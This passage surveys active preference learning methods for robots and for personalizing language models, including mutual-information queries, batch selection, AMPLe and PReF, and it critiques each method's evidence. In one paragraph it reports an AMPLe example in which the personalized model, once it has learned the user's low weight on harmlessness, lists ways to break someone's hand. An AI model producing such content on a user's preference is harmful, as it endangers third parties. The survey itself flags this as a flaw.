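The user study had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule produced each one. After every question, they rated how easy it was. Participants found the mutual-information questions easier in all three tasks. Those questions also gave them fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and this difference was statistically significant in the two simulations but not on the physical robot.

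At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants saw one trajectory optimized for each set of learned weights, and they significantly preferred the one whose weights were learned using mutual information. This is better evidence than the ease ratings, because an easy question can still be uninformative. But the study didn't test randomly chosen questions, so it doesn't show how much either selection rule improves on them. Participants ranked the features beforehand to encourage consistent answers, and people who hadn't done this might make more mistakes. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same comparison with the same design and result, so it probably describes the same experiment rather than an independent replication.

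### What the greedy rules guarantee

Sadigh and colleagues prove a bound on the number of questions needed for convergence. They also show that choosing questions one at a time removes an amount of volume within a bounded distance of what the best possible sequence would remove. That guarantee is weak if a pair of identical options removes as much volume as any other pair.

Bıyık and colleagues state that greedy selection by mutual information gathers at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information that the best sequence of questions would, if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For 95% of the information, it would need about three times as many. They assume a finite list of possible questions and ignore sampling errors.

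The proof uses a 1978 theorem about submodular functions, in which an item adds less the more items the set already contains. Mutual information has this property when the questions are fixed in advance, but not necessarily when the robot picks each question after hearing the last answer. Suppose the robot is 90% sure of one of two weight vectors, and the two vectors give opposite answers to some question, each with 90% reliability. Asking that question gives 0.21 bits on average. If the answer favors the less likely vector, the two vectors become equally likely, and asking again gives 0.53 bits on average. The proof therefore covers only questions fixed in advance, and would need a further argument to cover adaptive ones. It also concerns the number of bits learned about ω, not the precision of the estimate.

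Bıyık and colleagues also give a stopping rule. The robot subtracts a penalty for the person's time from the information each question would provide, and stops asking when the result is negative for every question. The rule is easy to apply once somebody has decided how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth, but the theory doesn't help with that decision.

### Asking several questions at once

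Choosing questions one at a time keeps people waiting while the robot computes, and it prevents several people from answering in parallel. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) therefore select a batch of questions before seeing the answers to any of them.

The ten highest-scoring questions are likely to be near copies of each other, so taking all ten would be a mistake. Biyik and Anari (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, instead use a determinantal point process, which draws random sets that rarely contain similar items. For two equally good questions with similarity s between 0 and 1, the chance of drawing both is proportional to 1 − s², so it is zero for exact copies.

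Asking questions in batches can take more questions overall, because the questions in a batch can't depend on each other's answers. When searching for a single number, seven truthful answers narrow its range to 1/128 of the original width if each question is chosen after the previous answer. A batch of three questions divides the range into four, so reaching the same precision takes ten questions, but only four rounds instead of seven. Batching can add fewer questions when there are several dimensions. If three weights each need their own binary search, batches with one question about each weight add none. Batches therefore make most sense when there are many features and computing a question takes long compared with answering it.

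### When each question requires a physical trial

The methods so far assume that the robot knows the features of a trajectory before showing it to the person. That is reasonable for the speed of a simulated car, but not for an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer walk. Its designer can choose the motor settings but can't know in advance how much energy a particular wearer will use. Park and Collins (2026) study this problem in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. In each round, the wearer tries a new setting and compares it with the previous one. The system has to simultaneously learn a forward model of how settings lead to outcomes and a reward model of how much the person likes those outcomes.

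Mutual information has a weakness here. It picks the setting whose predicted outcome would make the most informative comparison, but if the prediction is wrong, the wearer ends up comparing something else. Park and Collins propose a rule they call boundary lookahead, which works as follows:

1. Draw a few thousand possible settings and pick 32 whose comparison with the current one would be informative and whose outcomes further trials could help predict. These are the targets.
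2. Draw up a shortlist of at most 24 settings to try next, most of them high-scoring, with a few random ones.
3. For each setting on the shortlist, simulate both possible answers, update both models, and measure how much mutual information is still left in the 32 target comparisons.
4. Try the setting that leaves the least on average.

The mutual information left in the targets measures how much the system still has to learn about them. A trial therefore scores well if it settles many other comparisons, by improving either the reward model or the forward model.

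The test used 30 simulated users, eight settings and eight outcomes. Random trials took 958 queries to get 90% of new comparisons right, mutual information took 563, and the new rule, boundary lookahead, took 413. At two minutes per query, boundary lookahead saves 18.2 hours over random trials, but it still takes almost 14 hours, which is a lot to ask of one wearer.

However, much of that time goes into comparisons between outcomes with nearly equal rewards. The test comparisons were split equally among four ranges of difference in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated user's accuracy again fades as the difference shrinks, with the worse outcome picked only 0.23% of the time at a difference of 0.08 but 24% of the time at 0.02. For comparisons with a difference of at least 0.08, boundary lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 queries, or 100 minutes, and a wearer may not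 care about smaller differences.

Mutual information did worse than random trials on the easiest group of comparisons, with differences of at least 0.16, and with the largest number of outcomes tested. In the latter case, Park and Collins extrapolated the query count for runs that hadn't reached the target after 1,000 queries. They suggest that mutual information favors queries in parts of the outcome space with little data, where plausible reward functions extrapolate differently and so give very different predictions. Answering such a query gives many bits of information but improves few other predictions. The problem grows with the number of dimensions, since a cube has 4 corners in two dimensions and 256 in eight. Random trials avoid it because they are spread across the outcome space. If this explanation is right, the problem could also affect robots that know their features exactly,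 provided the reward is nonlinear.

The advantage of boundary lookahead also depends on what the model is used for. After 1,000 queries, mutual information was about as good as boundary lookahead at finding the best setting for one device. Boundary lookahead was better when Park and Collins restricted four of the eight settings to part of their range, in 210 different ways, and reused the learned models without asking more questions. Boundary lookahead took 1.15 seconds to choose a query and mutual information took 0.78, a difference that hardly matters when a trial takes two minutes.

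The simulated users had nonlinear rewards, so a weights model never reached 90% accuracy, no matter how many questions the users answered. Park and Collins instead use a Gaussian process, a flexible model of smooth functions, following Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues' *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020). Leaving out an outcome that mattered to the user sharply increased the errors, while adding an irrelevant one did little harm. Most tests drew the users' reward functions from the same family that the model assumes, but with three other families the error after 1,000 queries was still between 6% and 8%. No person has tried the method yet, and Park and Collins give no theorem about the number of queries.

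### Computing the best pair directly

Scoring thousands of candidate pairs is slow, and the best pair may not be among them. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, calculate the pair directly for the ideal-point model. Like Canal and colleagues' MCMV rule, their method, Info-Synth, chooses a pair whose dividing plane passes through the mean of the posterior, perpendicular to its widest direction. Its way of choosing the distance between the options is new and depends on a changed model of how people answer.

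In the usual model, if two options lie on either side of a fixed midpoint, answers become more reliable the further apart they are. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people also find it hard to compare options that have nothing in common. They assume that a person at w judges the squared distance to each option with an error proportional to that squared distance. The chance of preferring p to q is then the logistic function of

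(|w − q|² − |w − p|²) / (σ₀ √(|w − q|⁴ + |w − p|⁴)),

where σ₀ measures how noisy the person is.

Suppose σ₀ is 0.5 and the ideal point lies 1 unit to the right of the midpoint. When the options are 0.1 units on either side of the midpoint, the person picks the better one 63% of the time. At 1 unit this rises to 88%, and at 10 units it falls back to 63%, so Info-Synth chooses a moderate distance. The usual model, adjusted to agree at 1 unit, gives 55%, 88% and almost 100% at the same three distances.

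Nadagouda and colleagues don't discuss one consequence of the changed model. If all the distances shrink by the same factor, the probability of each choice stays the same. A person would thus choose as reliably between two almost identical options close to their favourite as between two very different ones further away. Provided the pairs shrink along with the posterior, accuracy doesn't fall during the search, so the search can be much faster than if it did. Such constant accuracy seems wrong for human tastes, and it is hard to reconcile with their own remark that near-identical options are hard to compare.

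On synthetic data in four dimensions, Info-Synth found the ideal point more accurately than random pairs did. It also beat an older synthesis method at σ₀ = 0.1, but only barely at σ₀ = 0.001. Nadagouda and colleagues concede that the older method wasn't designed for their response model, so part of the gain may come from using the right noise model.

They also tuned the controller of a simulated wheeled robot that had to follow a path. Info-Synth did best in every test, although choosing from a pool of candidates sometimes did about as well with more computation. They measured success by how small the tracking error was, which a computer can calculate without asking anyone. But they motivate preference learning with judgments such as whether a robot's path is too jittery, and a test based on tracking error gives little evidence of how well the method learns those.

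If the questioner can't show the computed pair, it has to use existing items. Replacing each computed option with the nearest existing item can produce a pair with quite a different boundary. Nadagouda and colleagues instead filter whole pairs, keeping those that should lose the least information, and calculate the mutual information only for those. They tested this by learning one user's preferences over Reddit summaries represented in 128 dimensions. Filtering predicted the user's choices about as well as scoring every pair and took much less time, but a test on one user can't show how well it works in general.

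### Telling people what to look at

A person watching two clips of a robot arm may not notice every difference between them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has already learned from demonstrations in which the teacher paid attention to some features and neglected others. An earlier method sorts the features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant, using votes from a language model to identify the irrelevant ones.

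The robot then corrects its posterior before asking any questions. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, forgets what it learned about the neglected ones, and sets the irrelevant weights close to zero. Merker and colleagues call the result an informed prior. Since nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, choosing pairs by mutual information automatically selects pairs that differ in those features. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. When it does, the response model assumes the person ignores all other features.

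A robot arm carried a utensil past a stove in one simulated scene and a cup of coffee past a laptop in the other. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, and one or two of the relevant features had been neglected. The comparison method started from the uncorrected posterior, as in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, and also used mutual information. With simulated answers, the informed prior improved reward over the comparison method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene.

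Asking the simulated person to focus worked less well. With the informed prior and one neglected feature, the reward peaked after a few questions and then fell. With the uncorrected posterior, explanations made the final result worse in all four settings. Someone who looks only at the distance to the laptop can show that they prefer more distance, but not how much extra cup tilt they would accept to get it. Their answers contain no trade-offs, as happens when one option in every pair is better in all respects. The limit on the length of ω also forces the other weights down as the laptop's weight grows.

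The user study gave different results. Twelve people each answered 80 questions in the coffee scene, 20 in each of four conditions that paired a corrected or uncorrected prior with an explanation or no explanation. After ten questions per task, the corrected prior and the explanation had each improved the learned reward significantly and by similar amounts, and using both improved it the most. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

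The results probably conflict with the simulation because the simulation assumes perfect attention. Without an explanation, the simulated person weighs all eight features correctly, apart from random noise, so focusing on one feature only loses information. Real people overlook features, and a hint about where to look can more than make up for the lost information about trade-offs, at least over ten questions.

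However, the study doesn't show that the robot learned what these twelve people wanted. The researchers told them the four objectives, showed them high-scoring example trajectories, and measured success against the same reward function for everyone. The initial demonstrations came from a simulated teacher, and the robot received the correct sorting of features. A participant who is told to focus on the laptop, and already knows that the cup should stay away from it, can hardly answer wrongly when one trajectory is clearly better.

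When participants ranked the four versions, they did not significantly prefer explanations. One said they weren't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features on their own. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot becomes more certain about the neglected feature. They haven't tested when to do this, or whether changing the instructions midway would confuse people.

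## Learning one user's priorities for a language model's answers

A language model can produce new options more easily than a robot can, because it only has to write two answers to the same prompt. But the features of those answers are harder to measure. A robot can compute how far a cup is from a laptop, whereas helpfulness and humour have no unit, so each answer needs a numerical score for each feature before any method can learn how much those features matter to a user.

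*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) uses existing models to score answers. For a conversational assistant, three separate models score each answer for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The paper's method, AMPLe (Active Multi-dimensional Preference Learning), takes these scores as given and learns how much weight the user gives each quality by asking which of two answers the user prefers. The weights are nonnegative and add up to one.

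### Counting agreements

Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for harmlessness, 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.2 for humour, and answer B scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2. B is better for anyone whose weight on helpfulness is more than 0.6 times their weight on harmlessness. This is true of 62.5% of possible weight vectors. For a user with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, B's weighted score is 0.29 higher than A's.

After each answer, the method multiplies the probability of every weight vector w by

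(1 − 2γ) · σ(β · y · w·Δr) + γ,

where σ is the logistic function, Δr is A's scores minus B's, and y is 1 if the user picks A and −1 if they pick B. With γ = 0 and a finite β, this is the usual Bradley–Terry update. AMPLe instead makes β infinite and γ positive, which leaves only two possible factors: 1 − γ for vectors that predicted the answer and γ for the others. With γ = 0.2, the answer "B" raises the probability of B's side from 62.5% to 87%.

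This is Nowak's update for noisy generalized binary search, which is the same as probabilistic bisection when there are two value dimensions. It assumes a constant error rate, although the simulated users' accuracy fades in the experiments.

A weight vector's probability then depends only on how many answers it agrees with. AMPLe's estimate is the most probable vector, so it is one that agrees with the most answers, with ties broken at random. The value of γ can affect which questions are chosen later, but not the estimate from a given set of answers. When the pairs are random, γ doesn't affect the questions either, so the formula guarantees that different values work equally well, apart from ties and sampling error. Oh and colleagues found that values from 0.1 to 0.3 work about equally well even with random pairs, and they present this as evidence of robustness.

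### The bias in the usual update

Oh and colleagues motivate the change with an example in which the Bradley–Terry update never finds the right weights. The user gives the two dimensions weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and always answers truthfully. In all but one of the pairs, the answers differ only by one point on the first dimension. In the remaining pair, one answer is four points better on the first dimension and the other is one point better on the second. The user chooses the latter, so the first weight must be below 0.2.

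With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that someone with a first weight of 0.1 would pick the better answer in the one-dimensional pairs 52% of the time, and someone with a first weight of 1 would do so 73% of the time. The real user always picks the better answer, so the update raises the first weight. If there are at least 19 one-dimensional pairs alongside the one trade-off and the questions are chosen at random, the estimate ends up at (1, 0), the opposite of what the user wants.

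AMPLe avoids this error because it counts only whether a vector predicts the answer, not how confidently. But the printed proof also puts AMPLe's expected distance from the true weights at zero, which is wrong. The estimate of the first weight can land anywhere between 0 and 0.2, which gives an average distance of 0.07. The average estimate is correct only because the true weight, 0.1, happens to be the middle of that interval. No update rule could determine the weights more precisely from these pairs.

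The example also depends on a wrong value of β, one that fits a fairly erratic user when the user in the example is perfectly consistent. Estimating β together with the weights would also fix the problem, because only a very large β can explain such consistent answers. The example is therefore a stronger argument against guessing β than against the Bradley–Terry model itself.

### Choosing pairs, and what the theorem covers

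AMPLe next asks about the pair for which the user's two possible answers are closest to equally likely under the current posterior. Sadigh and colleagues' volume removal uses nearly the same rule, but its flaw is that two identical options score best. AMPLe discards pairs with identical scores, and its step-shaped update gives nearly identical options no special advantage. But like volume removal, it doesn't account for how hard a question is for the user.

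The convergence theorem has four conditions:

- The boundaries of the available pairs cut the space of weight vectors into cells less than ε across.
- The user's true vector lies inside a cell, not on a boundary.
- The estimate comes from a list with one point per cell.
- γ is larger than the user's error rate on the hardest pair available.

Under these conditions, the probability that the estimate is more than ε away from the truth stays below a bound that decreases with every answer. Oh and colleagues say that this bound goes to zero, but they formally state only that it decreases, and their proof is a reference to Nowak. They suspect the rate is exponential but don't prove one. Nowak's exponential bound also requires a chain of gradually changing questions, and they don't check whether their pairs provide one.

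The last condition probably fails in the paper's noisy experiments. With β = 5 for the simulated user, a pair whose total values differ by 0.1 gets a wrong answer 38% of the time, which is more than the highest γ they report testing. Pairs with closer values get wrong answers more often, and a large pool will contain some that are nearly tied. Adding pairs makes the cells smaller and allows higher precision, but it also brings the error rate on the hardest pair closer to 50%.

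In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) take a simpler approach and choose all their questions before hearing any answers. Their algorithm calculates how often to ask each question so that no direction in weight space is neglected. For d dimensions, it needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions, or 10 for four dimensions. When people give numerical ratings, the squared prediction error after n questions is at most of order d²/n, up to logarithmic factors, so the error itself falls like d/√n. They derive similar results for rankings.

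### Four dimensions and no people

Oh and colleagues simulated all the users in the AMPLe experiments. Besides the assistant, they tested two summarization tasks. The first had three dimensions, and the second had four that GPT-4 scored (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance). For the assistant and the first summarization task, a language model that can follow stated weights wrote 320 answers to a prompt, and the experiments used 1,000 random pairs of these answers.

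The baselines combined random or near-even pairs with either update. In the first summarization task, with the same prompt throughout, these were the shares of pairs on which the learned weights predicted the wrong choice:

| Pairs and update | Truthful user, 10 answers | Truthful, 20 | Noisy user, 10 | Noisy, 20 | Noisy, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, Bradley–Terry | 19.4% | 15.7% | 14.1% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
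| Near-even, Bradley–Terry | 24.9% | 25.6% | 24.3% | 25.7% | 6.4% |
| Random, agreement count | 9.0% | 4.4% | 21.8% | 11.6% | 8.3% |
| AMPLe (near-even, agreement count) | 1.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2.8% |

The noisy user answered about 23% of the available pairs wrongly. AMPLe did best in every column. With random pairs and only ten noisy answers, however, its update did worse than Bradley–Terry, because the vector that fits the most answers may fit several wrong ones.

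The second row is surprising because carefully chosen pairs did worse than random ones for the first 20 answers, probably because volume removal tends to select near-identical options. Oh and colleagues didn't include the mutual-information rule, which avoids this flaw, among their baselines, so it is unclear how much of AMPLe's lead would remain against a Bradley–Terry method that selects questions sensibly.

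With four dimensions, AMPLe found the right weights within 20 answers from a truthful user and within 40 from one who was wrong about 10% of the time. It was slower when the prompt changed from question to question. Oh and colleagues chose true weights close to many boundaries, which makes high precision possible, but AMPLe also did best when they repeated the test with weights from across the space. They concede that a real person's weights may change from one task to another, whereas AMPLe assumes a single fixed vector.

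### Learning the dimensions from other people

AMPLe needs someone to decide in advance which dimensions matter. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, a method that learns the dimensions from the choices of many other users. PReF assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of J base functions, and that only the weights differ between people.

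Users' choices can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. A table for 84 users and 100 pairs has 8,400 entries. If eight base functions are enough, the probability of every choice can be calculated from eight numbers per user and eight per pair, or 1,472 in total. PReF first roughly estimates these numbers with a standard matrix factorization, then trains a neural network to calculate the base functions for new answers and adjusts the network and the users' weights together.

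The learned dimensions have no names and aren't unique. For example, length and formality could be replaced by their sum and difference, and if the weights were adjusted to match, every prediction would stay the same. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the main directions afterwards and got labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

For a new user, the base functions stay fixed, so PReF only has to learn J weights. It finds the direction in which the weights are least certain and has the language model write two answers that differ in that direction. This resembles Canal and colleagues' cuts across the widest direction of the posterior. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones, while training a separate model for each user took over 500 comparisons. PReF usually needs 10 to 20 answers from the user. More base functions can describe people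 in finer detail but add weights to learn. With 40 answers from each user, using more than six base functions brought little benefit.

Unlike Oh and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their method with people. They recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer answered 15 chosen questions and then, without being told of the change, compared 15 personalized answers with ordinary ones from GPT-4o. The personalized answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. (The histogram of individual results covers only 25 people.)

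This result is encouraging given only 15 questions, but the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalization. The personalized answers were revisions of the GPT-4o answers, selected from a large pool, and revision may have improved them for everyone. A better control would have been a revision selected for a different volunteer.

The data for the base functions is also hard to collect. PReF needs several people to judge the same pair, which most data sets don't offer. PRISM, a collection of conversations with about 1,500 people around the world, has no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate its participants. The base functions in the human study also came from simulated users. Other data sets have many answers from very few people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses a data set with about 3,750 comparisons from each of 40 people, along with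 data from 1,287 PRISM users who averaged six conversations each.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of data per user by representing each user as a probability distribution instead of a point. An encoder turns each of the user's past choices into a distribution and combines these distributions, counting the clearer ones more heavily. The user's weights then depend on how close the combined distribution is to each of several shared preference styles, so the method can draw on other users' data when someone has given only a few answers.

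On the most varied set of simulated users, this method predicted 95.1% of new users' choices correctly, compared with 90.5% for one model shared by all users and 81.1% for PReF. But the comparison supplied the answers in advance, so PReF couldn't choose its questions, which is its main advantage. The shared model's accuracy also suggests that the simulated users weren't very different from one another. On PRISM, where the choices come from people, personalization raised accuracy only from about 60% to about 62%.

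*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) studies users who visit once and answer a short series of questions, so the system has to use each user's record to help the next. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates the preferences all users share from those that differ between users.

### When a dimension is missing

Neither approach can give weight to something it doesn't measure. Suppose a user also cares about length, which isn't on AMPLe's list. If length varies independently of the listed scores, it acts like extra noise, so the search takes longer, but the proportions of the weights are still about right.

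The damage is worse if length is correlated with one of the scores. Suppose the user gains 0.5 for each point of helpfulness and 0.2 for each point of harmlessness, and loses 0.3 for each point of length. If every point of helpfulness adds a point of length, the net gain from a point of helpfulness is only 0.2. The system then gives helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight, although the true ratio is 5 to 2. Its predictions are perfect as long as this correlation holds. Once the model learns to be helpful in fewer words, the system will rank an answer with one more point of harmlessness above an answer with 0.8 more points of helpfulness, while the user would prefer the second. If the user disliked length even more, helpfulness would seem to have a negative weight. AMPLe doesn't allow negative weights, so it would set the weight to zero.

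Learning the dimensions from data makes such gaps less likely but doesn't rule them out. PReF can find a dimension only if the training answers differ in it and enough users care about it. A concern that few people share, such as whether a screen reader can handle the formatting, explains little of the variation in the table and may be lost when the method keeps only six or eight base functions. In the human study, some volunteers almost always preferred the personalized answers, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the base functions, which came from seven attributes of style and tone, may not have captured anything the second group cared about.

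One quick check is to show the user pairs of answers with equal scores on every listed dimension, repeating each pair. Someone who keeps choosing the same answer must care about something that isn't on the list. AMPLe discards these pairs because they carry no information in its model. The check can't detect the problem with length, though, if length and helpfulness always vary together in the available answers.

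The list of dimensions can also include some that shouldn't be up to the user. In one published AMPLe example, the user asks for the best way to break someone's hand. After five comparisons, when the estimated weights were still far off, the model refused and suggested seeking help. After ten, with a much better estimate, it listed several methods. The method worked as Oh and colleagues designed it to, but it accounts only for the user's priorities, not those of the person who could be hurt. A deployed assistant would probably need a minimum level of harmlessness that no user's answers can lower.

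### Mistakes that look like preferences

AMPLe's γ and the Bradley–Terry formula both treat a wrong answer as a random error that further answers will outweigh. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if the user makes systematic errors.

Their user repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which succeeds with some fixed probability, and learns from the results. An observer sees only the choices. In the simplest version of the bias, the user perceives a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v, whatever they believed before. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then appears to succeed with probability

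ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

To a biased user with u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, options that work 80% and 50% of the time seem to work 78% and 60% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really worked 78% and 60% of the time would see the same results, form the same beliefs and make the same choices. Biechy and colleagues conclude that no amount of observation can distinguish the two users. In simulations, classifiers trained on the choices of 10,000 users of each type did no better than guessing.

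Despite this result, the biased user still ranks the options correctly as long as u is larger than v, because ν then rises with μ. The impossibility disappears if the observer can see the real outcomes.

Confirmation bias does more harm. The more highly the user thinks of an option, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes, so they can stay with an inferior option forever. In one simulation, the biased user had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one after 1,000 choices.

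An observer can identify this kind of bias by making the user's favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of forced failures is enough for any desired reliability, provided that the bias is strong when the user is nearly certain, the user starts out confident enough in the option, and the observer knows the user's starting beliefs. In a simulation with a target error of 10%, 16 failures were enough to tell the biased and unbiased users apart, fewer than the 260 required by the proof. The simulated bias was extreme, with the user at first noticing only about one failure in 3,600, but the test also worked for considerably weaker biases.

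The negative and positive results thus concern different biases. It is still an open question whether observation alone can reveal confirmation bias, and forced failures reveal nothing about the simpler bias if v = 0. Biechy and colleagues also say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice and that systems should never fabricate outcomes.

Their model has no weight vectors, but the same confusion arises in AMPLe's setting. A user might have weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for friendliness but mistake a friendly tone for competence, so that each point of friendliness makes an answer seem half a point more accurate. The user's choices would then follow 0.7 times accuracy plus 0.65 times friendliness. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights match those of an unbiased user with weights of 0.52 and 0.48. AMPLe's estimate would converge on those weights, with less and less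 uncertainty.

Raising γ wouldn't help, because the same answers would still lead to the same estimate. Repeating the questions wouldn't help either, because this user makes the same mistake every time. Even AMPLe's active choice of questions isn't an intervention in Biechy and colleagues' sense, because the two users give the same answer for every possible pair.

To separate them, the questioner has to change what the user knows or sees while leaving the answers unchanged. This is easy for some biases. Shenfeld and colleagues showed their simulated judges every pair in both orders, which cancels any tendency to favour the first answer. To test the effect of the friendly tone, the questioner could add a reliable fact-check to both answers and see whether the user's choices shift towards the more accurate one. The size of any shift measures how far the tone had misled the user, but if there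 is no shift, the user may simply like friendly answers that much.

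## Sharing the answers between people and machines

In the methods so far, one person answers every question. A language model can answer the same questions in seconds for very little money, and developers increasingly let models label most of their training data. This saves people less work when the models all make the same mistakes, because only random mistakes average out over many answers.

### Several respondents and one target

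*Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization*, by Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero, extends probabilistic bisection from one respondent to several. The respondents answer yes-or-no questions about the location of an unknown target point in d dimensions, and each is wrong with a known, constant probability. A central controller maintains the posterior over the target's location and decides which questions to ask each respondent.

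In the sequential policy, the controller splits the posterior in half, asks one respondent which half holds the target, updates the posterior, and splits it again for the next respondent. Suppose the target lies between 0 and 1, a careful respondent is wrong 10% of the time, and a careless one is wrong 30% of the time. The careful respondent says the target is above 0.5, which moves the median to 0.722. The careless one says it is below 0.722, which moves the median back to 0.643. If the careful respondent had given the second answer instead, the median would have dropped to 0.599.

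Each answer lowers the expected entropy by the respondent's capacity, which is 0.53 bits for the careful respondent and 0.12 bits for the careless one. A round in which each respondent answers one question therefore lowers it by 0.65 bits.

The joint policy asks all the questions in a round at the same time. If the controller asked both respondents whether the target is above 0.5, the careless respondent's answer would add only 0.04 bits. The best questions partly overlap, so that every combination of true answers is equally likely. For example, the controller can ask one respondent whether the target is between 1/8 and 5/8 and the other whether it is between 3/8 and 7/8. The target is then equally likely to be in both intervals, only the first, only the second, or neither, with a 25% chance of each.

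Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero prove that both policies reduce the expected entropy by the same amount, the sum of the respondents' capacities, so asking everybody at once loses nothing on average. The information in a set of answers equals the information in the first answer plus what each later answer adds to those before it. No answer can add more than its respondent's capacity, and every answer adds exactly that much when the questions divide the posterior into equal parts.

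However, this result holds only if questions can be about regions of any shape. A comparison can only show which side of a flat boundary the target is on. In a plane, three simultaneous questions would need to create eight equal pieces, but three lines create at most seven. The sequential policy doesn't have this problem, because each comparison only has to cut the posterior in half. It is usually the better choice for learning preferences, unless waiting for answers is a serious drawback.

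For any policy, the mean squared error after n rounds is at least of order d·exp(−2nC/d), where d is the number of dimensions and C is the sum of the respondents' capacities in nats. If every position in a unit cube is equally likely at the start, the two respondents need at least 8 rounds to reach a typical error of 0.01 in one dimension, and at least 36 to reach the same error per coordinate in five dimensions. The paper's upper bound covers only one dimension, where 62 rounds are enough to reach that error. Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero call the extension to more dimensions a challenging open problem.

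### Choosing whom to ask

If only one respondent can answer in each round and all cost the same, the controller should always ask the most accurate one. When the costs differ, it should ask the one with the largest capacity minus γ times cost, where γ is the number of bits the controller would give up to save one unit of cost. The cost can include a person's fatigue as well as money.

Suppose the careful respondent is a person who costs 1 euro per answer and the careless one is a machine that costs 5 cents. The rule picks the person as long as γ is below 0.43 bits per euro, but it assumes a fixed number of questions. If the budget is fixed instead, the controller should choose the respondent that provides more bits per euro. The machine provides 2.4 and the person 0.53, so the controller should spend the whole budget on the machine.

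When the error rates aren't known in advance, as is often the case, the controller can keep a joint posterior over the target and the error rates, starting for example with every rate between 0 and 50% equally likely. The sum of expected capacities then replaces the sum of known ones, and the most informative respondent can change during the search. In general, the median is also no longer the best place to ask. With the starting assumption above, a new respondent's first answer has an expected capacity of 0.28 bits, but only 0.19 bits concern the target. The rest concern the respondent's reliability, so the rule may use questions to learn how reliable a respondent is.

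Tsiligkaridis later removed the central controller. In each step, one randomly chosen agent asks a question that splits its own belief in half, updates the belief with the answer, and averages the result with a neighbour's belief. In one dimension, all beliefs converge on the true position as long as at least one agent does better than chance and the network is sufficiently connected. An agent doesn't need to know its neighbours' error rates.

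### The human gain ratio

Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero also apply the model to a human expert and a robot searching for a peak in the energy spectrum of an unknown toxin. The robot can measure a peak's position very finely, but it confuses real peaks with false ones, which the expert can tell apart. In the model, the machine has a constant error rate, while the person's accuracy fades near the target. At a distance r between the question and the target, the person is wrong with probability

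1/2 − min(δ₀, μ·r^(κ−1)).

Here δ₀ caps the person's advantage over a coin flip, and accuracy fades faster for larger κ. The rounded peak from the first section corresponds to κ = 2. With δ₀ = 0.4 and μ = 0.45, the error rates are:

| Distance from target | Person, κ = 1.1 | Person, κ = 2 | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.1% | 36.5% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 14.3% | 45.5% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 21.6% | 49.6% | 40% |
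| 0.001 | 27.4% | 50.0% | 40% |

The human gain ratio measures what the person contributes. It is the upper bound on the mean squared error for the machine alone, divided by the bound for the machine and the person together. The ratio starts at 1, rises while the questions are coarse enough for the person to answer well, and then declines towards 1. It is larger when the machine is less accurate.

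This pattern is plausible, but the ratio compares two guarantees, and both are very loose when the ratio peaks. With κ = 2 and a machine that is wrong 40% of the time, the ratio peaks at 1.05 after about 150 rounds. The bound on the machine's squared error is then about 0.7, while always guessing the midpoint of the interval would keep the squared error at or below 0.25. The bound at the peak is the same for any machine error rate and looser for larger κ.

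The simulations are better evidence that the person helps. In 8,000 runs with κ = 1.1, adding the person to a machine reduced the error over a wide range of rounds. When the starting distribution had three peaks, the person and the machine together also had a lower error than two machines for much of the search. In the long run two machines should have the lower error, because a second machine speeds up the exponential decline in error, while the person's contribution shrinks to nothing.

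However, the simulation could hardly have shown the person becoming less accurate than the machine. It divided the interval into 1,500 cells, and a person with κ = 1.1 is wrong only 28% of the time even at a distance of one cell. The machine, which is wrong 40% of the time, is more accurate only within about three ten-millionths of the target, so the person was a much better respondent for most of the simulation.

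### When the target is a preference

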